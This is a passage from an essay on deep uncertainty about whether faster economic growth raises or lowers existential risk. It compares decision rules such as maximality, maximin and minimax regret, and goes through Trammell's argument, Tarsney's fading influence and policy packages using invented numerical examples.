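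Mogensen represents this ignorance with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. He applies the maximality rule, under which an option is acceptable unless some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Since Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value under some reasonable probabilities, a person who cares only about doing the most good may give to either charity. The same rule would allow a government either to take the ten-year leap or to refuse it.

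He doesn't insist that the rule is right, and he is inclined to believe the usual ranking of charities is correct. But he can't find a convincing decision rule that supports the ranking, counts the distant future and takes the uncertainty seriously.

### Four rules, one choice

The table applies four decision rules to the leap, with p anywhere from 50% to 90%.

| Rule | Verdict | Reason | What the rule requires |
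|---|---|---|---|
| Average the credences | Refuse | At 70%, the expected change is −0.11 | A way to weight the credences |
| Keep the whole range and use maximality | Either is acceptable | The leap does better at some credences and worse at others | Limits to the range |
| Maximin: make the worst case as good as possible | Refuse | The worst case is −2 with the leap and 0 without it | A list of models and a measure of "worst" |
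| Minimax regret: make the largest possible regret as small as possible | Refuse | The largest regret is 2 points with the leap and 0.7 without it | A list of models and a list of options |

Three of the rules favour refusing, but small changes can reverse each of those results. For example, averaging the probabilities of 50% and 90% gives 70%, which favours refusing. Some people prefer another reasonable method, which is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 1:1 and 9:1, so the mean is 3:1, or 75%. That makes the expected change +0.025, which favours accepting.

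What maximin recommends depends on whether "worst" refers to the change in humanity's chances or to the chances themselves. Suppose the leap raises survival from 65% to 65.7% in the optimistic model and lowers it from 80% to 78% in the pessimistic one. The lowest chance of survival is then 65% without the leap and 65.7% with it, so a government that applies maximin to the chances themselves should take the leap. Mogensen considers a version of maximin that ranks options by their lowest expected value across the range of credences. He objects that it requires extreme pessimism and can even require people to pay to avoid free information.

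Regret is the difference between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved. Refusing the leap would forgo 0.7 points if the optimistic model is right, and taking it would lose 2 points if the pessimistic one is. If the government could choose a smaller leap with proportional effects, a rule that minimises the largest possible regret would favour one of about two and a half years, which limits regret to 0.52 points in either case. But if the only options are the full leap or none, and we add a third model in which the leap raises survival by 5 points, the rule favours the leap. This holds however implausible the third model is, because the rule ignores probability.

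Maximality avoids these reversals by giving less guidance. Greaves doubts that it captures what is troubling about cluelessness, because it treats the choice like that of a donkey between two equally good bales of hay, who can just pick one. The cases differ in at least one way, since a small bonus settles a tie but may not settle a choice like this one. If the leap came with an extra 0.05 points of survival, someone whose credence was exactly at the break-even point should take it, but someone whose credence ranged from 50% to 90% would still face a range from −0.60 to +0.48.

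Greaves finds more promise in an interpretation under which it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. This explains why the choice feels uncomfortable, but it gives a government no more guidance than maximality does.

### Should people just use their best guess?

An orthodox Bayesian, who holds that a rational person always has precise probabilities, would reject this approach. On that view, a minister should settle on a number such as 70% and act on it. Greaves allows that this view may be correct. The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* argues instead that people should sometimes suspend judgement about whether one outcome is more likely than another. Both sides have a point in the case of growth. A minister has to decide, but nobody can justify choosing 70% over 76%, even though the two figures lead to opposite decisions.

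Lewis (2023) takes a middle position in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. He notes that saving lives may affect growth, scientific output and social stability, with unknown results for humanity's future. But he treats the resulting cluelessness as fragile credences, meaning that someone can have a best guess but expect it to change a lot with more thought or evidence. On this view, the minister may say 70%, but should be ready to pay for research before making a decision that depends on that figure.

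Another reply accepts ranges but objects to giving their extremes so much weight. According to *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, so the verdict shouldn't depend on exactly where someone draws it. Maximality does have this weakness. If the range ended at 73% instead of 90%, the leap would be unacceptable, and if it began at 75% instead of 50%, the leap would be compulsory. Giving the extremes less weight makes sense when they are outliers, but it helps less here because the break-even point lies well inside the range.

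Greaves also points out that everyday choices have the same structure. Someone choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children faces strong arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and most people manage without much anguish. The same calm may not be justified for growth, because most people choose a degree mainly for its effects on their own lives, which they can partly foresee. A government that changes the growth rate to protect humanity's distant future is acting for the sake of the effects it knows least about.

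### Trammell's argument for speeding up anyway

Trammell has argued on his blog that not knowing the sign can itself be a reason to favour faster growth. His argument has three premises:

1. Growth will continue more or less whatever anyone does, although people can change its pace.
2. Growth either always raises existential risk or always lowers it.
3. Nobody knows which.

If growth always raises risk and nobody can stop growth, catastrophe will come eventually at any pace, so speeding up can't lower the chance of long-run survival. If growth always lowers risk, speeding up raises that chance. Faster growth can therefore help but not hurt. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require estimating how likely each case is, so imprecise credences don't matter.

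In a made-up example, today's hazard is 0.1% a year. At the usual pace of growth, the hazard falls by 1% a year if growth is helpful and rises by 1% a year if growth is harmful. Doubling the pace of growth doubles both rates.

| | Usual growth | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Growth lowers the hazard | 90% chance of long-run survival | 95% chance of long-run survival |
| Growth raises the hazard | Certain catastrophe, after about 200 years on average | Certain catastrophe, after about 130 years on average |

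In the bottom row, speeding up doesn't reduce the chance of long-run survival, but people lose about seventy years. If the two cases are equally likely, speeding up is worthwhile only if a long future is worth more than about 1,500 years like the present ones. If there is only a 1% chance that growth is helpful, that threshold rises to about 150,000 years, so someone who hopes for a future of a million years would still speed up.

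The benefit also depends on growth bringing existential risk close to zero, rather than lowering it a little and leaving it there. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that, across a range of assumptions, lowering this risk is much less valuable when it is high. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century forever, for example, removing all of this century's risk would add only one century to humanity's expected future.

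A more serious problem is the argument's fourth premise, that if growth raises risk, continued growth makes catastrophe certain. This is false in the example of safeguards that improve with the calendar. Growth always raises risk there, but increasing k, the speed of technology, from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the chance of long-run survival only from 13.5% to about 8%. People in that world could still survive, so they have something to lose from faster growth. The same is true in the pessimistic model of the ten-year leap, so Trammell's argument can't settle that choice.

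The premise that growth is inevitable matters just as much. Suppose that in the bottom row of the table, people have a 0.1% chance each year of permanently escaping the danger, perhaps by agreeing to give up the technologies that make growth dangerous. Their overall chance of escaping is then 18% at the usual pace of growth and 12% at double the pace. Doubling the pace therefore loses about 6 points in the bottom row and gains only 5 in the top row. If the two rows are equally likely, even this small annual chance is enough to make slower growth better.

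Growth also probably does not always have the same effect. If the hazard depends only on technology, first rising and later falling as on a Kuznets curve, faster growth still improves the odds of survival. But if growth is harmful only until a fixed date, going slowly now and speeding up later can be safer. The argument is a good reason not to slow growth merely to postpone a catastrophe that nobody can avoid. Among the worlds where growth is harmful, however, policy should be based on those in which people can still change the outcome.

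### Does influence over the future fade?

Cluelessness would matter less if today's choices had little lasting influence, a possibility Tarsney calls Weak Attractors. A policy might make some good condition, such as humanity's survival or better government, more likely a century from now without making it noticeably more likely in a million years, because later events would erase the difference.

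Suppose there is a constant chance each year, r, that something erases the effect of a policy. The effect then lasts 1/r years on average, which is a century if r is 1% and a million years if r is one in a million. If humanity stays on Earth and each year is about equally valuable, halving r doubles the policy's long-run value. Tarsney also considers a future in which people keep settling space, so the value of each year eventually grows with the cube of time. In a simple version of that case, halving r makes the policy sixteen times as valuable.

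Small probabilities can therefore dominate the result. If there is a 99% chance that r is 1% and a 1% chance that it is one in a million, the effect lasts about 10,100 years on average, and 99% of that average comes from the unlikely case. Tarsney concludes that the distant future probably does matter most to anyone who maximises expected value and is willing to rely on tiny probabilities. For people who are unwilling, whether it matters most depends on facts that are hard to establish.

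If influence fades quickly enough, we should decide based on the foreseeable effects of growth, which are mostly good because growth makes people richer and healthier within their lifetimes. But we can't infer from this fading whether the effects that last are good or bad. Tarsney assumes that people have precise probabilities and deliberately leaves Mogensen's problem aside.

Greaves and Tarsney suggest a related form of caution when the evidence is ambiguous. People could start by assuming that any one choice hardly affects humanity's long-run prospects, and let weak arguments change that view only slightly. Applied to the ten-year leap, this might shrink the possible effects tenfold, from +0.7 and −2 to +0.07 and −0.2, but the break-even credence would still be 74%.

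### Packages, research and reversible steps

Governments can look for policies that help under every model. If a measure raises survival by 0.1 points in both the optimistic and the pessimistic model, it is better than doing nothing, whatever credence one gives each model. The leap has a higher expected value for anyone whose credence in the optimistic model is above 78%, but the measure is a sensible choice for someone who can't narrow their range of credences.

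Several policies can be good together even if each looks doubtful alone. Suppose a licensing rule for dangerous research lowers the chance of survival by 0.3 percentage points in the optimistic model, because it delays useful technology, but raises it by 2.3 points in the pessimistic model.

| | Optimistic model | Pessimistic model | Expected change, p from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year leap | +0.7 | −2.0 | −0.65 to +0.43 |
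| Licensing rule | −0.3 | +2.3 | −0.04 to +1.00 |
| Both, if their effects add up | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.35 to +0.39 |

A government that judged each policy separately could reject both under the maximality rule, even though adopting both raises the chance of survival whichever model is right. Mogensen illustrates the same fault with two bets that the philosopher Adam Elga devised. Someone may decline each bet and so give up a guaranteed gain of $5. A government can avoid this mistake by comparing whole packages of policies. This is also a reason to pair support for growth with safeguards against its possible harms.

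Research helps at every credence in the range. If the leap remained available, finding out for certain which model was right would be worth between 0.2 and 0.52 points. An imperfect study would be worth less. For someone with 70% credence, a study with an 80% chance of identifying the right model would be worth 0.27 points, and one with a 60% chance only 0.05. Researchers can't observe extinctions, but they can measure some of the factors on which the models differ, such as how long defences take to follow new dangers and whether safety research falls behind when development speeds up.

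Reversible policies give people time to use what they learn. A law that expires after three years is easier to correct than a permanent one. But a reversible policy can have irreversible effects. People can't unlearn a published method for making a virus, or undo the risk they ran while waiting years for a defence. A government can usually speed up development later more easily than it can make people forget what they have learned, which is some reason for patience as long as today's state risk is low.

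### Do stability and safety work escape the problem?

Greaves and Tarsney expect peace between great powers, better education and better forecasting to lower existential risk. They are much less sure about attempts to improve moral values or political institutions permanently, because people have tried to change both in competing directions for thousands of years, and nobody knows what would make an improvement last.

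However, uncertainty about how growth affects existential risk extends to any policy that affects growth. Peace and pandemic prevention, for example, may both speed up technological progress. The question is whether these side effects are large enough to change the sign of a policy's overall effect on risk.

Shulman and Thornley's proposed programme would cut existential risk over a decade by about 0.1 percentage points. If humanity then has a 65% chance of long-run survival, the programme raises the overall chance of long-run survival by about 0.065 points. In the pessimistic model, bringing technology forward by a year lowers that chance by about 0.2 points, so the programme would backfire only if it also brought all technology forward by more than about four months. Disease monitoring and better protective equipment are unlikely to do that, so uncertainty about growth is a weak objection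 to work of this kind.

Peace has larger side effects on existential risk than growth does. In the invented example of a great-power war, halving the chance of war lowered existential risk by 0.4 percentage points. On the same assumptions, faster technology would cancel this benefit only if a war would have delayed technology by about 13 years. But if a war would add only half a point to existential risk instead of four, a delay of less than two years would cancel it. The case for peace is therefore stronger than the case for growth, but it depends on war greatly raising existential risk.

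Mogensen also argues that nobody has good evidence that work aimed directly at the distant future achieves its ultimate purpose. He sees little prospect of getting any, because the results would take too long to appear. The worthy aim of safety work can therefore make it easy to overlook our cluelessness about its effects. A programme to make AI safer, for example, might mainly help companies sell more powerful AI. People can at least test the earlier steps, such as whether a monitoring system detects a new virus sooner or whether a safety method still works on a stronger model. Few such tests exist for a change in the growth rate of the whole economy.
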